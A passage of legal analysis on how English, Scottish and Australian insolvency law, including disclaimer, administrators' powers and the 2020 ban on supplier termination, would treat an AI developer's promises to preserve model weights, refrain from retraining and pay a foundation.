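The storage promise is worth about 564,000 over the full 25 years, at an illustrative discount rate of 5 per cent. A dividend of 4 per cent on that is about 22,500, which would pay for less than seven months of storage. This assumes that the foundation has the files and must pay someone else to keep them. A landlord gets the building back when the tenant's liquidator disclaims the lease, but the foundation may be left without the files, and it would then have to prove some other financial loss.

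A liquidator who saw a 50 per cent chance of a favourable finding would value the payment promise at 5 million before discounting it. The discount depends on the legal nature of the claim. In *Park Air*, Lord Millett distinguished a creditor who has finished performing, and so proves for a debt, from one who still has something to do, and so proves for the loss of a contract. If the foundation has nothing left to do, its claim is a debt that is not yet due. The Insolvency Rules 2016 discount such a debt by dividing it by 1.05 for each year between the start of the liquidation and the due date.

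Dividing 5 million by 1.05 five times gives about 3.92 million, and a 4 per cent dividend on that is about 157,000. If the foundation still had duties to perform and the liquidator disclaimed, the bond yield would apply instead. At the 8.5 per cent used in *Park Air*, the claim would be about 3.33 million and the dividend about 133,000, before deducting whatever the foundation saved by not having to perform. The liquidator should also avoid counting the five-year wait twice, once in the estimate and again in the formula.

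The 1986 version of the rule subtracted a flat 5 per cent of the original debt for each year. Lord Millett pointed out that this reduced any debt due in 20 years to nothing. The present formula avoids that result, which helps anyone whose payment depends on a judgment that may take decades.

A liquidator can revise an estimate in light of new information. If researchers established in the second year that the model had cooperated, the claim would rise to the full 10 million, or 7.84 million after the discount, and the dividend would be about 313,000. If they found that it had not, the claim would fall to zero. Whoever controls the inquiry therefore has some influence over the claim, but only while the liquidator still has money to distribute.

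A promise by deed should rank equally with other ordinary claims even if the promisee gave nothing for it. The judge in *Manning & Ors v AIG Europe (UK) Ltd & Ors* (2004), the High Court's first-instance decision in *SSSL*, restated the general rule of equal treatment, which does not depend on what a creditor gave in return. The foundation would still lose its claim if a court set the promise aside as a gift made too close to the insolvency.

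### Guarantors and existing property rights

A guarantee from a solvent third party would be worth far more to the promisee than a claim in the liquidation. The House of Lords confirmed in *Hindcastle Ltd v Barbara Attenborough Associates Ltd and others* (1996) that guarantors remain liable after a disclaimer. An office lease had passed from its original tenant to a second company, whose director guaranteed its obligations, and then to a third, which failed. The third company's liquidator disclaimed the lease, and the landlord sued the original tenant, the second company and the director for the rent.

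The defendants argued that nobody can owe rent under a lease that no longer exists. The judges answered that the Act releases the insolvent company and affects other people as little as possible, so the others remained liable as though the lease had continued. They overruled a 1901 decision that had released guarantors and that the businessman's lawyers had relied on in *Hans Place*. In 2009 the Court of Appeal applied the same reasoning to a former tenant who had guaranteed its successor, as Dowden (2009) reports in *Liability after disclaimer*.

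An investor that had guaranteed the payment promise would therefore owe the foundation the full 10 million after a favourable finding, however little the developer's creditors received. A guarantee from another company in the developer's group is less reliable. AIG had claims against several companies in the Save group for the same debt, but the companies all failed together.

Under *Hindcastle*, a landlord that takes the building back can no longer claim future rent from the guarantors, because it has treated the lease as over. A guarantor of the storage promise might similarly argue that a foundation that collected the files from the liquidator had treated the promise as over. The guarantee should state that collecting the files does not release the guarantor.

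In England, disclaimer generally leaves existing property rights intact. In *Hindcastle*, Lord Nicholls explained that a subtenant keeps its interest in the building when its insolvent landlord disclaims the main lease, because the landlord can escape its liabilities without ending that interest.

The High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, went further in *Willmott Growers Group Inc v Willmott Forests Limited* (2013). Willmott had leased forestry land to investors, mostly for 25 years, and some had paid all the rent in advance. After it failed, its liquidators received 54 binding offers for its assets, but nobody wanted the land with the investors' schemes attached. The court held that the liquidators could disclaim the leases and that this ended the tenants' rights. The tenants' right to occupy the land corresponded to Willmott's duty to let them occupy it, so one could not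 end without the other. One of the five judges dissented. XXIV's *Willmott Growers Group v Willmott Forests Limited in liquidation*, a summary by a barristers' chambers, points out that the tenants were left with only money claims in place of their property rights.

An English court would probably not follow the decision. Anderson (2014), in *The Law of Disclaimer*, gives seven reasons, among them that English law treats a lease as a property right and not merely a kind of contract, and that a disclaimer cannot take away vested property rights. The statutes also differ, since the Australian Act expressly includes leases among the contracts a liquidator may disclaim and gives tenants some protection that English tenants would lack, including a right to ask a court to set aside a disclaimer that harms them disproportionately.

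A foundation that already owns a disk with a copy of the weights should be safe under either approach, because the developer has no continuing duty that a disclaimer could end. Its position would be weaker if it only had a right to use a copy on the developer's servers. That right depends on the developer continuing to provide access, and in England it would normally be contractual anyway.

### Disclaiming or abandoning old weights

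A liquidator may also want to get rid of the weights themselves. The Act defines property very broadly and treats unsaleable property as onerous even if it imposes no burden, so a liquidator could probably disclaim the weights if nobody would buy them.

The courts read the power widely even when disclaimer harms the public. *Official Receiver v Environment Agency* (1999), usually called *Celtic Extraction*, concerned two insolvent companies whose waste-handling licences required them to do safety and clean-up work, which at one site might have cost £300,000. The Environment Agency argued that environmental law allowed a licence to end only by revocation or agreed surrender. The Court of Appeal allowed the liquidator to disclaim, because only clear words in a statute could exclude section 178. A developer's private promise to preserve its models would be a much weaker obstacle to disclaimer.

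According to *Disclaimers*, office-holders often abandon worthless assets that carry no obligations, without formally disclaiming them. For old weights, this could mean closing a storage account or wiping the disks before selling them. The liquidator would not have to serve a notice of disclaimer first, and the foundation might not hear about it.

If the liquidator does disclaim the weights, they become ownerless property, known as *bona vacantia*, and pass to the Crown, but the government lawyers who deal with such property do not have to claim it. Someone with a property right in the weights can apply within three months for a vesting order, which transfers the weights to them. A foundation with only a contractual promise would not qualify. People who remain liable in respect of the disclaimed property can also apply, which might help a guarantor of the storage promise.

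Dissolution has a similar effect on anything the liquidator has overlooked. Under the Companies Act 2006, whatever the company still owns at dissolution passes to the Crown, except property held on trust for someone else. The Crown can disclaim the property, and it does not take over the company's promises. By then the files may exist only on the disks of a hosting company that no longer has a customer to bill or a reason to keep them.

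### Scotland and Northern Ireland

The Insolvency (Northern Ireland) Order 1989 gives liquidators a power to disclaim in almost the same terms as section 178. Courts in Northern Ireland would probably follow the English decisions.

Scotland has no equivalent of section 178. A Scottish liquidator decides whether to adopt each contract, and if they decline, the other party has an ordinary claim for damages. The promisee would receive much the same dividend as in England, but the liquidator would not have to show that the contract was unprofitable. Scottish liquidators have less freedom to give up property. In *Scottish Coal* (2013), the appeal judges held that liquidators could not abandon the company's land or escape its statutory environmental duties, a stricter result than in *Celtic Extraction*.

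Scots contract law is more favourable to promisees than English law because it does not require consideration, and a company can bind itself by a promise made in the course of business even if nobody accepts it. If Scots law governed a published commitment to preserve a model's weights, and a court read it as a promise to someone in particular, the commitment would be more likely to be enforceable than under English law.

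## Why an administrator cannot reject a contract but may leave it unperformed

A Scottish liquidator deals with an unwanted contract by leaving it unperformed and letting the other party claim damages. An administrator in Scotland or England does much the same. Section 178 gives the power to disclaim only to liquidators. If the developer in the running example goes into administration rather than liquidation, its deed with the foundation therefore stays in force, and the administrator cannot end it by notice.

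The foundation gains less than it might expect from the administrator's inability to reject the deed. The administrator can still let the developer break it, the foundation needs the administrator's consent or the court's permission to sue, and any damages are an ordinary claim in the insolvency. The restraint promise is the most likely exception, because keeping it may cost the other creditors nothing.

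### The administrator's duties and the moratorium

An administrator must first try to rescue the company as a going concern. If that is not reasonably practicable, or if the creditors would do better another way, the administrator must seek a better result for the creditors as a whole than immediate liquidation would bring. The administrator may simply sell property to pay secured or preferred creditors only if neither aim can be achieved.

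Parliament set this order in the Enterprise Act 2002. Armour and Mokal (2004) explain in *Reforming the Governance of Corporate Rescue* that, before then, a bank with security over most of a company's assets could appoint a receiver who worked mainly for the bank. If a quick sale would repay the bank, the receiver had little reason to look for a better one. An administrator owes duties to all the creditors, even if a bank appointed them.

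During the administration, a moratorium protects the company from its creditors. Under *Insolvency Act 1986, Paragraph 43* (1986), nobody may start or continue legal proceedings against the company without the administrator's consent or the court's permission. According to 33 Bedford Row's *S.285(1) Insolvency Act 1986 Application for a stay of an action*, this protection can begin before the appointment, when someone applies to the court for an administration or when the company or its directors file notice that they intend to appoint an administrator. A foundation that hears the developer is about to fail may therefore already need permission to sue.

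The moratorium suspends the foundation's right to sue but does not extend the deadline for suing. Stevens & Bolton's *When the clock doesn't stop* reports a 2025 High Court ruling that limitation periods keep running during an administration and stop only if the company moves into liquidation. A promisee with a claim over an old breach should ask early for permission to sue or for a written agreement to extend the time limit.

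### The Rangers season tickets

Lord Hodge (2012) gives the fullest judicial discussion of an administrator's freedom to break a contract in *Clark & Whitehouse (Joint Administrators of Rangers Football Club Plc), Re Directions*. In May 2011, to raise money, the Glasgow football club Rangers sold season tickets that it had not yet issued. The buyer, the sports ticket dealer Ticketus, paid £20.3 million for tickets covering three seasons, and in September another £5.1 million for more tickets, some for a fourth season. Rangers agreed to sell the tickets to supporters as Ticketus's agent, ahead of its other season tickets, and to pay the proceeds into a separate account for Ticketus alone. That income was likely to make up about 60 per cent of the club's cash flow.

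Rangers went into administration in February 2012, owing more than £9 million in tax. The administrators hoped to reach a compromise with the company's creditors and sell either a majority of its shares or its business. Bidders would pay less for a club that had already sold so much of its income, so the administrators told them in the first sale document to assume that no future revenue would go to Ticketus. The administrators then asked the court whether anyone could stop them from terminating the Ticketus contracts in breach of their terms.

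Lord Hodge declined to answer that question directly because he needed to know more about the bids. The administrators could not reveal them in court because Ticketus belonged to a consortium that was considering its own bid. He did agree to decide what kind of rights Ticketus had and to explain how a court would approach a breach.

Ticketus relied on an English barrister's opinion that it held irrevocable licences to occupy seats, which were more than personal rights but less than property in the usual sense. The barrister also advised that in English law the ticket money would belong to Ticketus in equity as it came in. But Lord Hodge held that Scots law governed the property question, even though the parties had chosen English law for their contracts. Scots law recognises nothing between a personal right and a property right, and paying in advance does not turn the first into the second.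 Nor could Rangers hold the ticket money on trust, because the money did not exist yet. Ticketus therefore had only personal rights in return for the more than £25 million it had paid.

Lord Hodge began his analysis of the administrators' powers with ordinary contract law. An administrator has no special power to terminate a contract. An administrator who "terminates" one makes the company break its promise, unless the contract allows termination or the other party has committed a serious breach. If the company does break its promise, the other party can accept that the contract is over and claim damages, or insist on the contract and ask a court to order performance.

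He then considered when an administrator may properly leave a contract unperformed. The administrator must take reasonable steps to establish that performance would impede the purpose of the administration and would not be in the interests of the creditors as a body. This includes counting the damages claim that a breach would create and considering the other party's interests as a creditor. If the administrator has done so, a court will order the insolvent company to perform only in exceptional circumstances. The court can also intervene if the decision is conspicuously unfair to one creditor, but paying an unsecured creditor the same percentage as the others is not unfair in itself.

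This reasoning depends on the company being insolvent. Some companies in administration turn out to be able to pay all their creditors, and Lord Hodge found it hard to see how an administrator trying to rescue such a company could properly break its contracts. So if the developer were only short of cash for a few months, the foundation could expect it to keep all three promises.

If the developer really is insolvent, the foundation is in a position like Ticketus's, but probably weaker, because it is unlikely to have paid anything like £25 million for the developer's promises.

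### English decisions on restraining a breach

Lord Hodge found one English statement that contradicted his view. In *Astor Chemicals Ltd v Synthetic Technology Ltd*, reported in 1990, Mr Justice Vinelott rejected a comparison between administrators and receivers. Courts did not stop a receiver from breaking the company's contracts, because the receiver had a duty to sell assets for the secured creditor. On this reasoning, an administrator had no competing duty that could justify a breach, because the job was to manage the company's affairs.

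*Astor* would help a promisee a great deal if it were still good law. Lord Hodge thought that the 2002 reforms had made it out of date, because an administrator now has to act for the creditors as a whole, and that duty can conflict with one party's contract just as a receiver's duty to a bank once did. An English judge is not bound by a Scottish decision, but other English decisions also favour the administrator. Lord Hodge cited a 1991 case about an insolvent joint venture, in which the judge held that one of the parties could not use purely contractual rights to obstruct the administrators' plans.

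*BLV Realty v Batten* (2009) is closer to the foundation's situation. According to Estates Gazette's *BLV Realty Organization Ltd and another v Batten and others*, a company formed to redevelop properties had a £146.5 million bank loan facility and had hired BLV to manage the project. Work ran late and over budget, and the company went into administration. The administrators kept other contractors but dismissed BLV, whose competence the main contractors doubted. BLV asked the court to remove the administrators.

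Mr Justice Norris refused. He could not decide at that hearing whether the dismissal was a breach of contract, but held that even a wrongful dismissal would not necessarily breach the administrators' duties or be unfair to BLV. He described administration as "a form of class remedy", in which the interests of the creditors as a whole come before those of any one creditor. Maitland Chambers' *BLV Realty Organization Ltd v Mark Batten & Colin Haig (2009)* explains that the judge thought BLV was really trying to enforce its contract and keep its job, which was of no benefit to it as a creditor. If the dismissal was wrongful, BLV had a claim for money, but a court would not lift the moratorium for such a claim.

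A foundation that asked a court to remove an administrator for neglecting a model would face the same objection. Its unpaid claim makes it a creditor, but its concern for the model goes beyond its interest as a creditor. But Norris said in the judgment that it might suit the creditors to end most of a company's contracts and keep one that maintained its principal asset. For a failed developer, that asset may well be its weights, which would give the administrator a commercial reason to keep storing them until a buyer appears.

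Even a promisee with property rights can be refused permission to sue. In *Innovate Logistics Ltd v Sunberry Properties Ltd* (Lord Justice Mummery, 2008), a company rented a cold store in Derbyshire for more than £1.2 million a year under a lease that forbade it to share the building. On the first day of the administration, the administrators sold the business to a competitor and let it use the building for up to six months. The administrators accepted that this breached the lease. The store held about £20 million of customers' frozen food, and the administrators wanted the buyer to deliver it so that customers would pay the £8.9 million they owed the old company.

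The landlord wanted a court order ending the buyer's occupation. The trial judge gave it permission to sue, but the Court of Appeal reversed this. Under the test it applied, someone who wants to sue a company in administration has to show that it would be unfair to stop them. The court compares the loss they would suffer by waiting with the loss other creditors would suffer if the case went ahead. The court attaches great importance to property rights, but this landlord was going to receive the buyer's payments for the building and would lose little by waiting a few months.

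### When a court might order the developer to perform

A court is most likely to order performance when the promisee has more than a personal right and the order takes nothing from the other creditors. *Bristol Alliance Nominee No 1 Ltd & Ors v Bennett & Ors* (Lord Justice Rimer, 2013) met both conditions. A|Wear, a fashion retailer, was losing money on a shop in Bristol that cost it £340,000 a year. In 2010 its landlord agreed to accept a rent based on turnover. In return, A|Wear agreed to give up the lease on six weeks' notice from the landlord, and to pay the landlord £340,000 on doing so. The landlord's solicitors held this sum in the meantime.

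The landlord gave notice in December 2011, and three weeks later A|Wear went into administration. The administrators refused to complete the surrender because they hoped the £340,000 would return to the company, as it would if the lease ran its full term. The trial judge sided with them, but the Court of Appeal ordered the company to perform. Courts ordinarily enforce agreements to transfer an interest in land, and Rimer held that administration did not change this. The £340,000 was not among the assets available to creditors, so paying it to the landlord did not reduce their share. The landlord accepted that it would have to claim the VAT on that sum as an ordinary creditor, because the company would have had to pay the VAT from its own funds.

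The payment promise fails this test because, if a court ordered the developer to pay the foundation 10 million, the money would come from the other creditors. The result would be different if a solicitor already held the 10 million on terms like those in the *Bristol* case.

The storage promise has little more chance. Performing it would cost 40,000 a year long after the creditors had stopped benefiting from the files, and English courts are reluctant to order anyone to carry on an activity for years because they might have to keep supervising it. The foundation would do better to ask for a single act. If the deed required the developer to hand over a copy of the weights on request, at the foundation's expense, an order enforcing that duty would take no money from the creditors. The foundation would still have to persuade the court that damages were an inadequate substitute, which courts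 generally assume for land but not for a model's weights. The administrator might also object that a second copy would lower the price of the first. The foundation could answer by agreeing to keep its copy confidential and never use it commercially.

The restraint promise is the best candidate for an injunction, because English courts enforce a promise not to do something more readily than a promise to do something, and the company can comply by leaving the files alone. Australian law offers some support. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, commenting on a case about a Sydney synagogue that had gone into administration, regards the facts as unusual but draws the general lesson that an administrator is no freer than the company itself to abandon a contract. If an administrator wrongly terminates a contract and the other party insists on the contract, a court may grant an injunction that stops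 the administrator from acting on the termination.

Suppose the administrator plans to wipe the disks at the end of the month to save on hosting. The foundation needs permission to sue, and can argue that deletion is irreversible while a delay costs the creditors only about 3,300 a month. It can offer to pay that bill itself, and paragraph 43 allows the court to make this a condition of its permission. The foundation would then ask for a temporary injunction. Courts normally grant one only if the applicant promises to cover the company's losses should it later lose the case, so a foundation without money of its own may still struggle to get one. The foundation must also have given something of value in return for the company's promise.

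The argument is much weaker if a buyer wants to retrain the model. If the buyer offered 5 million more for weights it could alter freely, the money for ordinary creditors would rise from 40 million to 45 million, and their dividend from 4 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The restraint would affect bids as Ticketus's claim on the season tickets did, and a court would probably refuse to enforce it. The foundation could therefore realistically get an injunction against deletion if nobody wants to buy the weights, but it should not count on one to stop a buyer retraining the model.

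### When the cost of a contract gets priority

An administrator who uses a company's existing contract for the benefit of the administration may have to pay for it in full. In *Daniel Conway & Ors v Matthew Plass & Ors*, Judge Agnello (2025) applied a three-part test, which required that the company made the contract before the insolvency, that the contract continued afterwards, and that the office-holder chose to keep its benefit for the purposes of the insolvency. If all three are met, the cost ranks as an expense of the administration, which is a priority cost.

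The case concerned Argentex, a currency firm with 3,346 open transactions with its customers. Its banks had cancelled the matching contracts it relied on to perform them. The administrators asked whether leaving the customer contracts unperformed, or closing them out (ending each one early at its current value), would turn the customers' claims into priority costs. All sides agreed that leaving them unperformed would not. Customers whose contracts were in profit argued that closing out was different, because the administrators would be choosing to use a right in the contract. The judge accepted that closing out was a positive step, but held that it brought the administration no benefit under the contracts and that greater certainty about who owed what was not enough to give the claims priority.

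An administrator who ignores the storage promise therefore creates no priority cost. Paying a hosting company to keep the weights online during a sale does create one, but that money goes to the hosting company. The payment does not by itself mean that the administrator has adopted the separate promise to the foundation, which brings the developer nothing.

The foundation would be better off if the storage promise were part of a contract that earned the developer income, such as a research institute's agreement to pay for access to the model. An administrator who collects the institute's fee for another six months has probably chosen to keep the benefit of the contract, so the developer's obligations for those months get priority. The 20,000 cost of storage over that time would come out of the assets before ordinary creditors received anything, whereas an ordinary claim for the same sum would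 produce a dividend of 800.

The payment promise gets no priority if the model finished cooperating before the administration began, because the administrator has not chosen to take anything further under the deal. If the administrator kept using the model under a continuing deal, a court might have to decide whether all of the 10 million had priority or only the part that related to the later work. To avoid that risk, a careful administrator would either stop relying on the deal at once or negotiate a new one.

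### Selling the business without its promises

Administrators often sell a company's business and leave its debts behind. The buyer acquires the assets it pays for and takes on only the contracts it agrees to, with employment contracts the main exception. In *Innovate Logistics* the buyer wanted the customers but not the lease, so it left the lease with the old company. A buyer of the developer's models could similarly leave the foundation's deed with the old company, which would no longer have any weights.

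The foundation might accuse the buyer or the administrator of inducing the developer to break its contract, which can be a separate civil wrong. Lord Hodge thought that an administrator who had properly considered the creditors' interests would probably have a defence, and that a buyer who merely responded to the administrator's invitation to bid would not be liable. He acknowledged that an English judge had been more cautious about this in 2011. A buyer's lawyers might therefore prefer the foundation's written agreement to the sale.

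These sales can happen very quickly. The UK company behind Fetch.ai, a platform for AI agents that trade with one another, went into administration in January 2024. Two months earlier, a court had ordered it to pay a company called Wonop about $746,000, plus interest and costs, for failing to deliver promised cryptocurrency. Chief Judge Briggs (2026) recounts in *Wonop ApS v Simon Jagger & Ors* that the administrators sold the business at the very start of the administration, for £1.27 million, to a company associated with Fetch.ai's founder. Most of the price went back to the founder, who had taken security over the company's assets shortly before.

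Wonop wanted to challenge the price and structure of the sale, but did not apply to replace the administrators until 16 January 2026. Four days later the administrators filed a notice to dissolve the company, which had no money left. Another judge appointed replacements the next day, but Briggs held that the administration had ended when the registrar registered the notice on 26 January. He did not have to decide whether Wonop's criticisms of the sale were justified. A foundation that wants a say in where a model goes should therefore approach the proposed administrators before their appointment if it can, because they may have agreed a sale by the time they are appointed.

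### Moving from administration into liquidation

An administration normally ends within a year unless the creditors or the court extend it. If there is money for unsecured creditors, the administrator can turn the administration into a voluntary liquidation by sending a notice to the registrar of companies. The change takes effect on registration, usually about three days later, and the administrator becomes the liquidator unless the creditors choose someone else. The same person may therefore gain, within days, the power to disclaim the storage promise that they lacked as administrator.

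A|Wear moved into liquidation less than a year after its administration began. The trial judge had expected the liquidators to disclaim the Bristol lease almost as a matter of course. A court can also order a company in administration into liquidation. Wedlake Bell's *Kession Capital Ltd* (2026) describes a March 2026 case in which the judge made a winding-up order after the company's administrators applied unsuccessfully for directions.

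Some companies never reach liquidation, because an administrator can, with the court's permission, pay the unsecured creditors directly and then file a notice to have the company dissolved. Nobody disclaims the storage promise, but it ends when the company is dissolved, about three months after the registrar registers the notice. Liquidation would make less difference to the restraint promise, because a liquidator probably could not disclaim it either, for the reasons the Court of Appeal gave in *SSSL*.

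### Real leverage or a formality

A lawyer for the foundation could argue that it has real leverage because the administrator cannot reject the deed. The deed still binds the developer, the administrator needs a good reason to break it, and a bidder for the weights may worry about a dispute with someone who claims a say in their use. If the administrator hopes to rescue the company, the promises will still bind the company after the administration unless its creditors agree to a compromise.

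The administrator's lawyer would call the lack of a power to disclaim a formality. The foundation cannot sue without permission, its damages claim would receive the same dividend as in a liquidation, and a single notice can move the company into liquidation, where the liquidator can disclaim. The foundation could not block a compromise either, because its claims are worth at most about 1 per cent of the developer's debts, and creditors holding three-quarters of the debt voted can usually bind the rest.

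The second reading is better for the payment promise and for 25 years of storage, but it understates the importance of the restraint promise and does not account for how cheaply an administrator could settle the matter. Copying the weights costs the developer almost nothing, so an administrator who wants a quick sale could reasonably give the foundation a confidential copy in exchange for its written agreement to release the developer from the deed. The foundation should propose this exchange before the sale, because once the buyer has the weights, the administrator has no copy to give and no reason to negotiate.

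## The 2020 British ban on ending supply contracts because of insolvency

An administrator can trade a copy of the weights for the foundation's release only if the files still exist, and a developer's files are often on another company's servers. Hosting contracts commonly let the provider close the account when the customer becomes insolvent. Many countries refuse to enforce these insolvency termination clauses. The barrister Nigel Cooper (2021) explains in *Termination Rights in the Event of Insolvency* that, until 2020, English judges generally accepted them and asked only what the contract meant.

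The *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* changed this by adding section 233B to the Insolvency Act 1986. The section stops suppliers from ending their contracts with a company because it has become insolvent. It does not make the company keep its own promises, and the company's customers can still end their contracts, as the lawyer Lindsay Ellis points out in *Avoiding the insolvency snare* (2020). The ban may therefore keep a model's weights online for some months, but it gives the foundation no new claim and can even take away rights that a promisee has negotiated.

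### How section 233B works

The ban starts when the company enters any of seven procedures: administration, liquidation, provisional liquidation, administrative receivership (in which a secured lender appoints the office-holder), a voluntary arrangement with creditors, a short moratorium that leaves the directors in charge, or a restructuring plan (once a court has ordered meetings to vote on it). A company's inability to pay its debts does not trigger the ban by itself. The procedure must have begun on or after 26 June 2020, but the contract can be older.

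From then on, a clause in a contract to supply goods or services to the company has no effect to the extent that the contract or supply would end, "or any other thing would take place", because of the procedure. Nor can a clause entitle the supplier to end the contract or do any other thing for that reason. The Act doesn't define "any other thing". According to DLA Piper's *UK Corporate Insolvency And Governance Act* (2020), the government's explanatory notes give one example, a change in payment terms. The law firm Pinsent Masons, discussing the same phrase in an earlier provision, adds price increases.

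The section also suspends rights to terminate that arose before the procedure began. Suppose the firm that maintains the cooling system in the developer's data centre goes unpaid in March, and its contract lets it terminate from 1 April. It can do so until the developer enters administration on 10 April. After that, it cannot use that right until the administration ends, and it cannot make payment of the March bill a condition of further work. A supplier that hears its customer is in financial trouble therefore has a reason to terminate early, which may contribute to the insolvency.

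A supplier can still terminate if the office-holder agrees or, in procedures that leave the directors in charge, if the company agrees. Otherwise, the supplier must persuade a court that continuing the contract would cause it hardship. DLA Piper says suppliers may also terminate for new breaches, such as failure to pay for work done during the administration. As worded, the section also does not affect an agreed end date or a right to terminate on notice without giving a reason, because neither depends on insolvency. A hosting provider that may close any account on 30 days' notice could probably use that right, although an administrator would argue that the insolvency was the real reason.

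### Exclusions and the older rules for utilities and IT

Under Schedule 4ZZA to the *Insolvency Act 1986*, section 233B does not apply if either the company or the supplier is a bank, an insurer, an investment firm, a payment institution or one of several other kinds of financial business. An AI developer that became a payment institution, perhaps so that its agents could make purchases for users, would lose the section's protection for all its supply contracts. The schedule also excludes some types of contract, including loans, financial leases, derivatives and public-private partnership projects. Lenders can therefore still demand early repayment when a company becomes insolvent, and Allen & Overy's *UK Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act* advises companies to talk to lenders before an insolvency procedure starts.

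Because of these exclusions, section 233B does not stop an insurer that covers the promised 10 million, or a bank that holds it in escrow, from using a clause that ends its services when the developer becomes insolvent. Small suppliers were also exempt at first, but that exemption expired on 30 June 2021.

Separate rules protect an insolvent company's supplies of utilities and IT. Before 1986, gas, electricity and water companies could refuse to continue supply until somebody paid the old bills in full (The Gazette, *The continuation of supplies during insolvency proceedings*). Section 233 of the Insolvency Act ended this, but a utility may still require the office-holder to guarantee the new bills personally (*Management by administrators, liquidators, etc*, 2020).

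In October 2015, as CMS's *Administration and the protection of essential supplies* explains, the government extended these rules to a wide range of IT supplies, including software, website hosting, and data storage and processing. *The Insolvency (Protection of Essential Supplies) Order 2015* also added section 233A, which disables insolvency termination clauses in contracts for these supplies when the customer enters administration or a voluntary arrangement. Section 233A covers only contracts made on or after 1 October 2015, and where it applies, it takes precedence over section 233B's rules on termination.

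Suppliers can end a contract a little more easily under section 233A, *Further protection of essential supplies*. They can do so with consent, on grounds of hardship, or if a new charge goes unpaid for 28 days. They can also demand a personal guarantee and, according to Pinsent Masons, cut off the supply if the office-holder has not given one within 14 days.

### A cloud provider that stores the weights

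Suppose a cloud provider stores the weights for the developer, which has missed three monthly payments and owes 10,000. Their contract dates from 2024 and lets the provider close the account and delete the files as soon as the developer becomes insolvent.

If the developer enters administration, section 233A disables that clause. The provider cannot require payment of the overdue 10,000 before it continues, and its ordinary insolvency claim for that debt will pay 400. But it can charge the full price for each new month and ask the administrator for a personal guarantee. An administrator who hopes to sell the weights will probably pay.

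In a liquidation, section 233B makes the clause ineffective instead. The provider can still ask for a guarantee, because section 233 also covers IT supplies in liquidation. Allen & Overy find it unclear why the 2020 ban applies in liquidation, presumably because a liquidation seldom leaves a business to rescue. One reason is that a liquidator also needs the files, in order to sell them. Allen & Overy would have preferred rules closer to section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, under which an insolvent company that wants to keep a contract must generally make good its past defaults. Under such rules, the provider would receive the whole 10,000 if the office-holder kept the account.

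None of this protects the weights if nobody wants to buy them. The office-holder can stop paying for the hosting contract, let the provider terminate it or, in a liquidation, disclaim it. The provider may then delete the files, and it has no duty to tell the foundation, which is not a party to the contract.

A separate agreement between the developer, the provider and the foundation could deal with this cheaply. The provider would promise to warn the foundation before deleting anything, and to let it copy the files or take over the payments. The planned deletion should trigger the foundation's right, rather than the insolvency, because section 233B might disable a right that insolvency triggers.

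### How well the ban has worked

The ban helps only if suppliers obey it, and the evidence on that is limited. Walton and Jacobs (2022) evaluated the Act for the government in *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020*. They interviewed 55 people, mostly insolvency practitioners and lawyers, and sent a survey to 1,517 practitioners, of whom 91 gave usable answers. Practitioners serve as office-holders, so the ban makes their work easier. Suppliers, who bear its costs, were not surveyed.

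Among the practitioners, 48 per cent thought the ban worked fairly or very well at stopping suppliers from withdrawing, and 24 per cent thought it did not. They were less sure that it stopped suppliers from demanding extra "ransom" payments to continue. The Insolvency Service's *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act Post Implementation Review* (2023) reports 38 per cent favourable and 34 per cent unfavourable answers on that question, with a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

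Enforcement is a bigger concern for a model's weights. In Walton and Jacobs's survey, 28 per cent of respondents saw no effective way to enforce the ban, 23 per cent thought enforcement possible but not straightforward, and most of the rest did not know. The survey also found that 39 per cent believed suppliers were unaware of the ban. A cloud provider unaware of it might close the account automatically, and a court order would come too late if the files had already been deleted. Walton and Jacobs expect office-holders to take legal action only over critical supplies, and only if it costs less than paying the ransom the supplier demands. With 10,000 of arrears at stake, an administrator who needed the files quickly might pay.

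The Insolvency Service estimated that the ban benefits business creditors by £83.4 million a year, although the two parts of its estimate add up to only about £76 million. Before the Act, the government had forecast £534 million. Most of the later estimate depends on the assumption that the ban turned 1 per cent of the 15,595 annual liquidations, or about 156, into administrations. Creditors recovered an average of 10.53 per cent in an administration and 0.51 per cent in a voluntary liquidation, and the Insolvency Service counted this difference as a benefit of the ban. But companies that go into administration probably have more worth saving already, so the calculation may overstate the benefit.

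The review also put the cost to suppliers at zero, compared with a forecast of £341 million. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's estimates of regulatory costs, passed the review but questioned this figure. In *Corporate Insolvency and Governance Act 2020* (2023), it asked why suppliers would ever leave insolvent customers if staying cost them nothing, and noted that the hardship provision was untested.

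The Insolvency Service had found no use of that provision by 2023, and there seems to have been no reported decision on it by December 2026. In the survey, 52 per cent of practitioners could not say whether it was effective. One practitioner had quoted the ban to a supplier without mentioning the exception for hardship, which the practitioner thought the supplier knew nothing about.

The Act does not define hardship. Stevens & Bolton, writing about the same test in section 233A, expect a court to weigh the supplier's interests against those of the unsecured creditors. A large cloud company would struggle to show that storing one customer's files at full price caused it hardship. A small supplier would have a better case, especially since Walton and Jacobs found that insurance against a customer's failure to pay usually ends when that customer enters formal insolvency.

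### A promisee who supplies services to the developer

The ban can also apply to a promisee. A promisee that wants the option of an injunction has to give something for the promise, and if it gives a service, it becomes one of the developer's suppliers. A research institute that tests the developer's models each year, in return for fees and the payment promise, is clearly a supplier. It is less clear whether the trusted people in Nardo's scheme are suppliers. They promise to recommend the developer publicly, but the Act does not define services, and a court might not regard a recommendation as one.

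Suppose the institute's contract lets it stop work if the developer becomes insolvent, and makes the 10 million due immediately. Section 233B disables both clauses. If the developer broke its restraint promise by retraining the model a month before the administration, and the institute had not yet terminated, the institute must also wait until the administration ends to terminate for that breach. Until then it has to keep working for the developer, even though the restraint promise was the one it cared about most. It can insist on payment for new tests but cannot refuse to do them because old fees are unpaid. The administrator may still leave the payment promise unperformed.

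Losing the early payment clause does the institute limited harm, because even with the clause it would have had only an ordinary insolvency claim. Even if everyone accepted that the model had cooperated, the clause would have raised the institute's dividend only from about 313,000 to 400,000. Losing the right to stop work may matter more, because that right was the institute's main source of bargaining power.

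The same wording could sometimes help a promisee. A developer might include a clause in its contract with the institute that ends the developer's duties concerning the model if the developer becomes insolvent. Section 233B covers anything that would take place because of the insolvency procedure, and its wording is not limited to clauses that favour the supplier. Read literally, it would make the developer's clause ineffective and preserve the institute's claim. A court might resist that reading because Parliament meant to protect insolvent companies. Section 233B would not apply to a deed with a foundation that supplies nothing to the developer, so the clause would stand and the foundation would probably have no claim.

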